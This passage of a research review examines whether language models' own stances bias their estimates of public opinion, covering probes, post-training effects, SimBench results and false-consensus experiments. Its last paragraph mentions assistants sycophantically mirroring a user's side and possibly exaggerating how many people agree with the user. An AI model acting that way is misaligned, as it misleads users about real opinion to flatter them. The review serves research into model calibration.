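But the probe had been trained on other groups' answers to the same questions. Robbani therefore added a baseline that ignores the group and predicts the average of the other groups' real answers to each question. This baseline was more accurate than every probe in the study. For groups defined by age and party, its error was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the probe and 0.300 for the token probabilities.

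The probes were also almost useless for telling which groups favoured an answer more than others did. On each question, Robbani ranked the groups by predicted opinion and compared the ranking with the real one. Across the six kinds of group, the average correlations were between 0.02 and 0.07 for a probe on a whole layer and between 0.06 and 0.11 for the token probabilities. Correlations above 0.8 would have been possible even with the surveys' sampling error. The probe's advantage came from better estimates of how people in general answer each question, which it could have learned in training. Jahanparast and colleagues' gain might have a similar source, which could be checked by leaving the group out of the prompt.

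Another part of Robbani's study avoids the problem because it doesn't train anything on survey answers. It measures how far apart two groups are in the model's activations and how far apart they are in Pew's surveys, then correlates the two distances across all pairs of groups. Robbani did use the survey results to choose attention heads, but tested those heads on prompts or groups that weren't used to choose them. The correlation reached 0.63 for groups defined by age and party and for those defined by education and income, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for race and religion. Similar wording in the group names explains part of the correlation, since "30–49" resembles "50–64" more than it resembles "Hindu". But a clear correlation remained for five of the six kinds of group after Robbani corrected for wording.

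This is better evidence that the model itself has learned which groups think alike. That knowledge is fairly general, averaged over hundreds of questions. When the prompt also contained a survey question, the match weakened for five of the six kinds of group, and for education and income it fell from 0.67 to 0.10.

The model also doesn't make much use of it when answering. Replacing the whole description of the group in the prompt changed the token probabilities by less than 2 percent of their error. Pew found an 11-point gap between two age groups on one question, but changing the age in the prompt moved the prediction by only 1.7 points. If Llama's outputs are as insensitive, even a score of 0.94 for edited features could mean a change of only a point or two.

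### Estimating votes without training on votes

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise parties from their policy statements on voting-advice websites, rather than to estimate the parties' support directly. The probes scored about 0.99 out of 1 on new statements, compared with 0.33 after training on shuffled party labels and 0.24 with random weights. They then found model components that pointed in the same direction as each party's probe, measured how strongly descriptions of voters activated those components, and averaged the results to estimate how each party's support was distributed.

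The probes' training data contained no vote shares, so they couldn't have learned the election surveys' answers from it. To test whether the policy statements alone explained the gains, the team also put the same statements in the prompt, and the model often did worse that way.

The estimates were often closer to election surveys than token probabilities were, but results varied across the seven models and six countries. The largest gains were for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. For most countries, the method had a greater advantage in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Either the activations kept information that the outputs lost, or the tuned models' token probabilities were a less accurate baseline. Ball and colleagues caution that the activations reflect associations learned in training and don't mean that a model holds political preferences.

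### Political perspective and the model's own stance

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) also found political perspective in activations. They prompted three small chat models to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, and trained a probe on every attention head to predict the politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale based on votes in Congress. Predictions from the best heads, mostly in the middle layers, had correlations of about 0.85 with the real positions of politicians left out of training. The same probes worked when the prompt named a news outlet instead, with a correlation of 0.80 for Llama 2. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction made the models' essays more liberal or more conservative.

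These probes detect the perspective of whoever the model is imitating. Kim and colleagues also used them to score essays word by word, including essays that set out both sides of an issue. A liberal score for one paragraph of a balanced essay is weak evidence of how the model would answer if asked for its own view.

Two other studies probe models' preferences, which are closer to stance. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a probe that predicts which of two words a model prefers from its activations for those words, for use when the model declines to respond. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a probe that predicts which tasks a model tends to choose, such as mathematics over harmful requests. Neither study involves estimates of public opinion.

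None of this work shows that a model's stance and its population estimates depend on different features, or that one can change while the other stays fixed. Some findings suggest that the features overlap. When Ball and colleagues amplified their party components, party names became more likely even in answers to questions such as which ice cream a person would order. Components this general could affect both a stance and an estimate. Robbani also cites work by Gilg and colleagues, who found that a model uses largely the same internal mechanisms for preferences when it plays opposed personas.

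In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang came closest to a direct test by pushing a model's activations along an ideological direction like Kim and colleagues' and measuring the effect on tasks that included detecting political bias and simulating voters. Simulated votes are answers given in a persona, so they don't show how the push would affect an estimate of public opinion. A researcher could push the activations in the same way and ask the model both for its own view of a policy and for the share of Americans who support it. The test would need a comparison with random pushes of the same strength, because strong edits can damage a model's answers in general. When Robbani copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another and amplified the change fivefold, the predictions moved away from the first group's real answers, when they should have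 moved towards them. This happened for all three kinds of group tested.

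## Models compared before and after post-training

Post-training gives an assistant most of its stance. If it also damages what the model knows about public opinion, the base model should give better estimates than the assistant made from it. Researchers can test this on open models, since developers often publish both versions. Some find that post-training makes a model much worse at matching the spread of human answers, while others find that it helps on average. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

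### Why a slight preference can become near-certainty

In preference training, each reply earns a reward based on people's ratings. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model trained on reward alone can end up writing odd text that happens to score well. Let $p_0(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ before this training, $p(a)$ its probability afterwards, $r(a)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The training looks for the probabilities that maximise

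$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The solution is

$$p(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(a)/\beta}$.

Suppose a model initially puts 60 percent on "yes" and 40 percent on "no", which matches the public. Raters slightly prefer "yes", so its reward is 0.2 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of "yes" by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the split becomes 92 to 8. If the raters had preferred "no" by the same margin, the split would have become 17 to 83, and the model would have wrongly put the majority on "no".

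The result depends on the size of the reward gap relative to the penalty. A gap of 0.02 would move the split only from 60–40 to 65–35, and with no gap it would not move. A reward for declining to answer would make both "yes" and "no" rarer without changing the ratio between them. In theory, then, training a model to be neutral distorts these probabilities less than training it to take a side.

Hu and colleagues give a related explanation for the loss of variety. Ordinary prediction training heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so a base model learns to cover all the common answers. Training with a reward and a drift penalty penalises a model much less for leaving out an acceptable answer, as long as the answers it does give earn a high reward.

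This reasoning applies to the answers a model gives, but a written estimate of public opinion is a separate output with its own reward. Suppose the same model, when asked what share of people would say yes, writes "about 60 percent" four times in ten and "about half" six times. If 60 percent is accurate and raters prefer it by 0.2, the formula raises its frequency from 40 to 83 percent. Training on rater preferences can therefore make the written estimate more reliable, even though it makes the answer probabilities a worse forecast.

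Post-training won't always reward accurate estimates of public opinion, because raters may not know the correct figure or may prefer a vague "opinion is divided" to a number. The same network also produces both statements of its own stance and estimates of public opinion, so training on the statements may change the estimates in ways that a formula treating each prompt separately doesn't capture. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether post-training damages written estimates.

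### Answer probabilities become overconfident

In the best-known early result, Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99 percent. No survey of Americans came near that. But the rating came from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, so it may have been the model's own answer rather than its estimate of public opinion.

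Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *SPECTRUM TUNING*, made a cleaner comparison, using the answer probabilities of the base and post-trained versions of three open models. Their seven datasets ranged from national surveys to film reviews and random draws. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two sets of shares from their midpoint. The base version was closer to the target in 20 of 21 comparisons, the exception being Llama 3.1 8B on a synthetic urn-drawing task.

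In a separate test, the models predicted a person's next answer to the World Values Survey from some of that person's other answers. The table shows the error on national surveys and the loss on this second test. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's real answer, so lower is better.

| Model | Version | Error on national surveys | Individual answers predicted correctly | Average loss |
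|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 0.094 | 42.1% | 1.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Post-trained | 0.270 | 40.4% | 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 0.088 | 41.1% | 1.74 |
| Qwen3 14B | Post-trained | 0.274 | 40.6% | 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.108 | 41.6% | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Post-trained | 0.163 | 39.4% | 1.76 |

Post-training lowered the share of correct predictions by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, but the loss rose far more, at least for Gemma and Qwen. A loss of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of 22 percent for the real answer, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2 percent. The post-trained Gemma picked the right answer almost as often as before, but when it was wrong, it was so confident that it gave the right answer almost no probability.

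The survey comparison also makes the base models look better than they are in one respect. They put only about half of their probability on valid answers, and the researchers rescaled that half to total 100 percent. The post-trained models put more than 90 percent on valid answers. A base model asked the same questions without examples would often give no usable reply.

### Repeated answers become less varied at each stage

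Jang and colleagues traced the loss of variety through post-training in OLMo-2-7B, a small open model whose developers released a version from every stage. They gave the model five tasks with the odds stated in the prompt and had it make one choice at a time. The average total variation distance between its choices and the stated odds was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

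The error also rose in three other families of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, from about 0.2 in the base versions to between 0.34 and 0.54 after post-training. One of these was Mistral-7B, whose developers say it had instruction tuning but no training on human feedback, so the reward formula can't be the whole explanation. Instruction tuning usually shows a model one good reply per request, which may also teach it to settle on a single answer.

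More training doesn't always increase the error. The Qwen2.5 base model had an error of 0.203. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on text and computer code, had a slightly lower error of 0.168, while Qwen2.5-Instruct, made from the same base model, had an error of 0.540.

These comparisons had a possible flaw, because the base models received three worked examples and the post-trained models received none. To address this, Jang and colleagues calculated how instruction tuning had changed OLMo's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), added different amounts of that change to the base model, and gave every version the same prompt. The error rose from 0.236 with none of the change to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125 percent of it. The difference in prompts therefore explains little of the increase in the earlier comparisons.

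The prompt supplied the odds, so these results don't show that the models forgot anything about public opinion. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote lists of 20 choices in one reply, its average error on the same five tasks was 0.08 before post-training and 0.06 afterwards. It had become worse at making varied choices one at a time, but not at writing out a distribution. Jang and colleagues caution that OLMo's stages build on one another, so the rise at each stage doesn't measure what that kind of training would do alone.

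### Written percentages often improve

Hu and colleagues got more favourable results with SimBench. They compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions, which they call instruction-tuned, and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured as entropy. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8. On the most divided questions, post-training lowered the score.

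On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24. Gallup's latest result on the death penalty has an entropy of almost 1. Many of the questions people argue about most would therefore fall in the range where post-training lowered the score.

The researchers used two regressions to separate the benefit of post-training from its harm. In the first, they estimated that post-training lowered the entropy of a model's estimates by 0.11. In the second, they estimated that a model's score rose by 15.60 points for each unit of entropy, with post-training held constant. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 1.74 points through reduced entropy. The second regression also gave an estimated direct gain of 6.46 points from post-training, which Hu and colleagues think came from better instruction-following. The net effect was a gain of 4.72 points.

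SimBench uses token probabilities for base models and written percentages for post-trained ones, so the "direct" gain of 6.46 points includes any benefit from asking for written percentages. A check in the paper suggests that this benefit is large. When post-trained models were scored on their token probabilities instead, every model tested did much worse than it had with written percentages, often scoring far below zero.

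This largely reconciles SimBench with *Spectrum Tuning*. Studies will usually find that post-training makes estimates worse if they read probabilities from both versions, but may find that it improves them if they let the post-trained model write percentages. The second comparison is closer to practice, because someone using an assistant to estimate public opinion can ask for percentages. But it doesn't show whether the base model would have written equally good percentages.

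### A flat guess looks good on divided questions

The apparent harm on divided questions is also hard to interpret, because a model that always answers 50/50 can have a smaller error on them than a model that correctly identifies the leading side but exaggerates narrow leads.

| Survey result | Error of the 50/50 guess | Second model's estimate | Second model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 40 points | 85/15 | 5 points |
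| 76/24 | 26 points | 82/18 | 6 points |
| 55/45 | 5 points | 68/32 | 13 points |

If post-training turned the first model into the second, it would reduce the error by 35 points on the first question and 20 on the second, and increase it by 8 points on the third. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern, but the model here had no knowledge that post-training could remove.

Base models can predict people's answers better than a uniform guess, and the best of them, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9 on SimBench. But Llama-3.1-70B scored only 1.2 before post-training, barely better than a uniform guess, and 16.6 afterwards. Base models as a group also became more accurate as people's answers became more evenly split, as a uniform guess would. A better test of whether post-training loses knowledge about divided questions would be whether the base model identifies the more popular answer more often than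 the post-trained model does.

The second model's 13-point error would still lead a user to think that a close contest was settled. Models don't always exaggerate leads, though. Liu and colleagues found that the percentages three models wrote for the World Values Survey were too even on average.

### Small models lose and large ones gain

Hu and colleagues' full results suggest that the effect of post-training depends largely on model size. All five pairs of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored lower after post-training, while seven of the eight larger pairs scored higher. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 8.8 to −12.0, whereas Qwen2.5-72B rose from 13.3 to 27.6. Small models may be bad at turning what they know into percentages, which only the post-trained versions had to do. This is a simpler explanation than post-training erasing knowledge of public opinion, since there is no obvious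 reason why that would happen in small models but not large ones.

Results for successive versions of OLMo-2 support this. The base scores in the table come from token probabilities and the others from the same request for percentages, so the last three rows are directly comparable.

| Version of OLMo-2 | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After instruction tuning | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
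| After preference training | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

Preference training raised the score by 30 points in the 13-billion-parameter model, recovering most of the apparent loss from the previous stage. It raised the largest model's score by 8.5 points but lowered the smallest model's by 8. So preference training, which does much to shape a model's stance, has no consistent effect on written estimates. In Jang and colleagues' test, the same stage made the 7-billion-parameter model's repeated choices less accurate.

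### The same request before and after

A fairer comparison would ask the base model for percentages too. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did this with the same four stages of OLMo-2-7B in the first version of *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. The questions came from three surveys, and the score was 100 × (1 − normalized Wasserstein distance).

Post-training improved the estimates on the World Values Survey but made them worse on Pew's surveys of Americans and on the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. On the Pew questions, the estimates got worse during instruction tuning and changed little in the later stages. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that OLMo's post-training data suits some populations better than others.

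They also trained a regression on human answers to correct the model's percentages. The corrected estimates were about equally good at every stage on the Wellcome questions and got only slightly worse on Pew's. But a correction trained on human answers can score well without using the model's estimates at all, so these results don't establish that the model kept the information and its percentages only needed rescaling.

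Something similar seems to have happened with other models in the same paper. On the World Values Survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large scored 75.2, 64.6 and 72.8 before correction, and all three scored 80.3 afterwards. Identical scores would be unlikely unless the correction produced nearly the same answer whatever the models had written. Such a score would stay steady through post-training even if the model had lost its knowledge of public opinion.

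The test was also small. The researchers kept a tenth of their 92 questions for testing, so the result depends on about nine questions, though each had separate results for many groups. The model had 7 billion parameters, the size at which SimBench found the worst written estimates. The study shows that a drop can occur even when both versions get the same request, but it gives little evidence about larger models.

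### Training on problems with one right answer

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards a model for finding a single correct answer, which might make it worse at recognising that people disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this with posts and chatbot replies that several people had labelled. The models predicted, for example, what share of the annotators would call a post hateful. This is a population estimate, but of paid annotators rather than the public.

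The researchers compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary assistants built on the same base models. On items where the minority view had between a third and a half of the labels, the reasoning models were closer than the assistants to the human split in only 18 percent of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, many of which had little disagreement, they were closer in 62 percent. SimBench likewise found that one kind of training improved estimates where people agreed and worsened them where people disagreed.

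A flat guess of 50 percent again has an advantage on the disputed items, where it is never off by more than 17 points. But the researchers used the same methods for both kinds of model, so the difference can't come from how they asked. Reasoning itself can't explain it either, because telling the ordinary assistants to reason step by step made them more accurate in 70 percent of comparisons on disputed items.

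The comparison is still not a true before-and-after test. The reasoning models and the assistants had different post-training from the same starting point, so they differ in more than the kind of reward. The four smaller reasoning models were also trained to imitate text from the full DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning of their own. The result gives reason for caution about reasoning models from early 2025, but it is only weak evidence about safety tuning.

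### Conspiracy theories and manipulation

The evidence most relevant to safety tuning is the leading models' low SimBench scores for predicting people's answers on conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism, which developers might not want an assistant to express. In one item, people say whether they think the US government knowingly helped the attacks of 11 September 2001 to happen. In another, they say whether they agree that you should never reveal your real reasons unless it is useful to do so.

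Refusal doesn't explain the low scores, because every model returned percentages in the required format, sometimes after several attempts. A subtler kind of avoidance could explain them. A model trained to reject conspiracy theories might make a stance-related error by putting too many people on "definitely false", reporting what people ought to believe instead of what they do believe. But a model could also overestimate belief in conspiracies because the news covers it so much. The SimBench score would be just as bad in either case, so the signed errors are needed to distinguish the two.

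Hu and colleagues cite other work in which models struggled to play villains or hold unusual views. This suggests that post-training discourages certain roles, but playing a manipulative person is a different task from estimating how many people approve of manipulation.

The models may also have lost knowledge during post-training, but Hu and colleagues report scores by dataset only for their leading models. These are all post-trained assistants, so there are no base-model scores on these questions for comparison.

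The samples may explain part of the models' errors. The Machiavellianism answers came from 73,489 volunteers who took a personality test on a website and chose to share their results. People who look for a test of how manipulative they are may not resemble the public. But the prompt mentioned the website, and the models made much smaller errors on a general personality test from the same site. So volunteer sampling can't fully explain the errors unless the two tests attracted different people.

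The conspiracy answers came from 26,416 people in 20 countries, but the prompt gave only the year of the survey. A model that estimates American opinion accurately could still be wrong about the full sample if it treated the respondents as American. However, the prompts for Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, were equally vague, and the leading models did well on it.

The low scores on the conspiracy and Machiavellianism questions are probably also partly due to how well the uniform guess does on them, and not to unusually large errors by the models. In a regression on nearly 208,000 estimates, Hu and colleagues accounted for differences between models and for how divided people were. Errors on these questions were then about 0.02 smaller, in total variation distance, than on Afrobarometer. This is an average over many models, and the leading ones may differ.

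So the low scores are only weak evidence of harm from safety tuning, especially given GPT-4.1's high score on right-wing authoritarianism.

### How to isolate safety tuning

None of these comparisons separates safety tuning from the rest of post-training. That would require two versions of one model that differ only in their safety data. OLMo is a good candidate because its developers have released the whole training process. A researcher could train one version on the full set of examples and another with the examples of refusal, caution and neutrality replaced by an equal number of ordinary ones. The two versions shouldn't share a reward model that favours caution, because preference training would then restore some of what the researcher had removed.

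The researcher would save a copy, or checkpoint, of both versions after each stage and use the same wording to ask every checkpoint for percentages. Base models often need examples to produce a valid reply, so every checkpoint should get the same examples. The model should also be fairly large, because the percentages a 7-billion-parameter model writes could be too inaccurate to show any effect of the safety data.

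The comparison should include questions about views that safety tuning discourages and questions about harmless subjects on which people are just as divided. If safety data made estimates flatter in general, errors would grow on both kinds of question, but if it interfered only with particular subjects, they would grow only on the first kind. The signed errors would show whether the model had begun to understate support for the views it had learned to reject.

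Even an increase in error limited to those subjects wouldn't prove that the model had lost information. To test this, the researcher could give the affected checkpoint real survey results for a few similar questions, then ask it about new ones. If its estimates became as accurate as those of the version trained without safety data, the information would still be there, and the safety training would have changed only how readily it appeared in the model's answers. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the leading assistants of 2026, because their developers publish neither the base models nor the safety data.

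## Experiments that change the stance and measure the estimate

Researchers can also change a model's stance without repeating its post-training. They can assign it an opinion in the prompt, tell it to stay neutral, or train an open model further on one side's arguments. If they change only the stance and the estimate changes, the stance affects the estimate.

Comparing the stance a model already has with the errors it already makes can't show whether the stance causes the errors. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compares models' estimates with polls from the 2024 US presidential election. Many of the models put the share of people with a favourable view of Kamala Harris at 60 to 80 percent or more, when polls showed opinion split almost evenly. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller and changed direction depending on the poll. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*,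 gave 24 assistants of that period 11 political tests, and most of the tests placed them left of centre. Training text that was more favourable to Harris than voters were could have produced both this lean and the error in her ratings.

### False consensus in people

Ross and colleagues' 1977 experiments on the false consensus effect involved 504 students, according to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench*. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives the result for a request to wear a sandwich board that read "Repent". About half the students agreed, and they expected 61 percent of others to agree too. Those who refused expected only 30 percent to agree. The true share was near 50 percent, so both groups erred in the direction of their own choice.

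The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that there is nothing necessarily false about this. Your own choice is a sample of one from the population, and if you know little else, you should use it. Suppose you have no idea how common a choice is and consider every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After learning that one person made the choice, your best estimate is two-thirds. After learning that one person rejected it, your best estimate is one-third. That person can be you, so two sensible people who chose differently can be 33 points apart. If both also know how the same $n$ other people chose, the gap between their estimates should be

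$$\frac{1}{n+3}$$

which is about 4 points when $n$ is 20 and 0.1 points when $n$ is 1,000.

By this standard, the 31-point gap over the sign is defensible only if the students knew almost nothing about one another. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement replied to Dawes in 1994 that people give their own answer too much weight. In their experiments, people's estimates still leaned towards their own answers after they learned how others had answered. People also gave their own answer more weight than a stranger's, although the two are equally informative about the group.

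### Whether a model's stance is evidence about the public

Dawes's argument works because a student belongs to the population whose behaviour is being estimated. An assistant isn't a member of the public, and its stance may come from its developer's policy. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model to favour the death penalty and another to oppose it. American opinion is the same in both cases, so the two copies should give the same estimate, and any gap between them is an error.

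A stance that a model picked up from its training text is a little different, since it reflects what some people wrote. But the model learned from the text itself, which contains far more information than a single stance. McCoy and Prelec describe people in a similar way. In their statistical model, a person's opinion and their prediction about others both come from the information the person has received, and the opinion doesn't cause the prediction.

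Even if a model's stance were a random draw from the public, it should barely affect the model's estimate on a well-polled question. If the model already has the result of one poll of 1,000 people, adding its own stance should move the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. Dawes's defence therefore applies only to obscure questions, where the model has little other evidence.

### Four stories and an assigned choice

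Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested the effect on obscure questions of this kind. They gave four of Ross's stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. In the stories, a student decides whether to

- write a term paper alone or in a group
- sign a release for a supermarket commercial
- pay a speeding ticket that contains a mistake, or contest it
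- vote for or against spending on space research.

The prompt gave the model the role of an undergraduate with a particular name, gender and nationality. There were 40 such characters, half Korean and half American.

The researchers first let the characters choose for themselves. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 characters made the same choice, which left nobody on the other side to compare them with. So the researchers told each character that it had picked one option, asked what percentage of the public would agree, and then did the same with the other option. Since the story and the character stayed the same, the assigned choice explains any difference between the two estimates.

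The table shows how many points higher the estimate for the first option was when the character had supposedly chosen it. The last column shows the gap between the two groups of real students in 1977.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Speeding ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
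| Space research | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

The models' shifts average 10.6 points, a little over half the students' 19.3. They also vary far more from story to story. The students' gap was close to 20 points on all four stories, but no model's shift was consistent across them.

Claude 3's estimate on the term paper shifted by 20 points because it put agreement with its character's choice at 60 percent either way. It estimated that 60 percent would work alone when its character had chosen to work alone, and 40 percent when its character had chosen a group. GPT-4 did the same on space research. A model could produce this pattern simply by answering that about 60 percent would agree with it, and it might stop doing so on a question where it has memorized a poll. On the term paper, however, GPT-4 estimated that about 60 percent would work alone whichever option it had been given, as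 a model with a stable estimate of the population should.

Choi and colleagues report that 12 of the 16 shifts were statistically significant. I would put little weight on that count, because the 40 characters

 differ only in name, gender and nationality, and their 40 replies are much more alike than those of 40 people. Nationality did matter in places. On space research, Claude 3's shift was 17.3 points for American characters and 1.0 for Korean ones.

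The researchers also placed a passage of reasoning before the question. These are the shifts for the supermarket story:

| Text before the question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Llama 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Reasons for the assigned choice | 20.0 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 47.9 |
| Reasons against it | −9.5 | −29.5 | −3.3 | −33.0 |
| Unrelated reasoning | 19.5 | 27.7 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

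When the prompt gave reasons against the assigned choice, the shift reversed in all four models, so the estimates followed the argument more than the choice. On space research, the reversal was clear only for Llama 2. Llama 2's jump from 1 point to 37 after an irrelevant passage also suggests that some of these shifts have little to do with opinions.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4's shift on space research from 20.0 points to 0.3, and Claude 3's on the supermarket story from about 25 to 6.6. But GPT-4's shift on the supermarket story rose to 24.5 points when it had to reason and then reconsider. Many assistants in use in December 2026 reason before they answer, so the shift sizes found in 2024 may not apply to them.

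The experiment changed a character's choice, not the assistant's own stance. When Claude 3 was free to choose, all 40 of its characters preferred to write the paper alone. Its estimate still fell to 40 percent when the prompt said the character had chosen a group, so the estimate followed the role rather than the model's usual preference. Dawes's argument also applies here, because the prompt gives one student's choice and no other data. By that argument, a shift of up to 33 points could be reasonable, and only Mixtral's shift of 40.5 points exceeds that.

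### Attempts with newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeat Ross's experiment with newer models, but neither measures the effect cleanly. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) had model agents state a preference and estimate what percentage of others shared it. The estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 points too low, the reverse of the human effect. But the "others" were repeated answers from the same model, and nearly all of those answers agreed. If a model prefers option A 95 times in 100 and estimates that 80 percent of others do, its estimate is 15 points too low for its own answers but could still be far too high for people. Bose therefore treats the result as an artefact and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population.

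The result does suggest that a model's estimate doesn't just reflect how often it would give the answer itself. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reports a more extreme example from GPT-3.5, an old model. It agreed in 95 percent of its samples that experience is imperative to run a country, but answered in only 40 percent that other people would agree. Of 22 people who rated the statement, 19 agreed and 21 thought others would.

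*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) covers ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, and lets them choose freely. It combines false consensus with three other topics in a single score for agreement with human findings. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 out of 1, depending on the model and how much detail about the participant was in the prompt. A combined score can't show how far a model's choice moved its estimate. Free choice is also a problem because a model that always chooses the same way provides no comparison, which is why Choi and colleagues assigned the options.

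### Personas that misjudge the other party

A model that plays a person may need to reproduce that person's mistakes about public opinion. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce such mistakes. They gave models, mostly base models, long life stories written as interviews, and matched the resulting personas to real Democrats and Republicans in earlier surveys.

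One of the surveys asked partisans whether each party's supporters would undermine democracy to help their own side. People expect this of the other party's supporters far more than those supporters expect it of themselves. On the study's scale, the gap was 0.445 for real Democrats and 0.398 for real Republicans. Personas played by Qwen2-72B had similar gaps of 0.381 and 0.374, while those played by Llama 3.1 70B had gaps of only 0.193 and 0.158. GPT-4o, tested with a different way of building personas, had slightly larger gaps than the real partisans, at 0.460 and 0.499. Its answers also varied so little that its gaps, measured in standard deviations, were about twice the human ones.

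Typical partisans misjudge the other party, so a model imitating one well should do the same. The mistake belongs to the character, and the model may well give a better estimate without a persona. Powdthavee and Geiger offer some support for this, since their models' estimates reproduced people's tendency to judge others by themselves and to underestimate climate action. A model can predict such mistakes on purpose only if it has learned how people go wrong.

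To tell whether the model was playing the persona or had the wrong figure, a researcher has to ask the same question without the persona. The results of Choi and colleagues are open to the same doubt, because real students overestimate how many people agree with them, and a model that plays a student convincingly should too.

An assigned identity can also outweigh information in the prompt. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from 526 American voters whose hostility to the other party fell by 0.21 on an 11-point scale after they received and discussed balanced policy briefings. When GPT-5.1 was given the briefings while playing personas with the same demographics, its hostility score rose by 0.50, with increases for Democratic, Republican and independent personas. After briefings on subjects such as the history of pasta, its score fell. Wali and Tayyab conclude that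 political content made the model answer like a stereotypical partisan. None of the other four models showed a clear reversal, and the questions asked about the personas' attitudes, not for estimates of public opinion. Still, a researcher who adds accurate poll results to a partisan persona's prompt shouldn't assume that the answers will reflect them.

### Models fine-tuned to hold other opinions

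Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can change a model's stance without asking it to play a character. Rozado found that modest amounts of politically slanted data were enough to move models to chosen positions on the political spectrum. The political tests in that study measure the test-taker's own beliefs, so they don't show whether a model moved to the left would also estimate that the public is more left-wing.

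*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows that such training can easily have side effects. Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just under 100 examples each, in which the assistant names its favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal states and the other Southern teams. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

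Both copies' political answers changed in much the same way, with no clear tilt to the left or right. The original model rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5 out of 9, and both copies often rated it at 0. Terry suggests that the examples may simply have taught the model to voice opinions, which it had previously declined to do. They may also have damaged the model, since the copies sometimes gave incoherent explanations for their ratings. Terry asked nine questions about the model's own views and none about what share of people hold those views.

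Adding that second question would take little work, but the results could be hard to interpret. If a researcher trained only a left-wing copy and its estimates got worse, the cause could be its new stance or the kind of damage Terry saw. A right-wing copy trained on mirrored examples would have similar damage but the opposite stance, so a difference between the two copies' estimates would suggest that stance was the cause. A third copy, trained to hold firm opinions about something harmless such as sports, would show how training a model to be opinionated affects its estimates apart from any political stance.

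The training examples must also leave out claims about how popular an opinion is. Political writing often includes phrases such as "most Americans agree", and a model trained on one side's articles would learn that side's account of the polls along with that side's opinions. Its estimates could then shift because it had read false figures, even if its stance had no effect.

### The user's opinion and instructions to be neutral

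Users often reveal their own opinion before they ask what others think. Nogueira and colleagues found that assistants tend to mirror the side a user argues, and a sycophantic model could also exaggerate how many people agree with the user.

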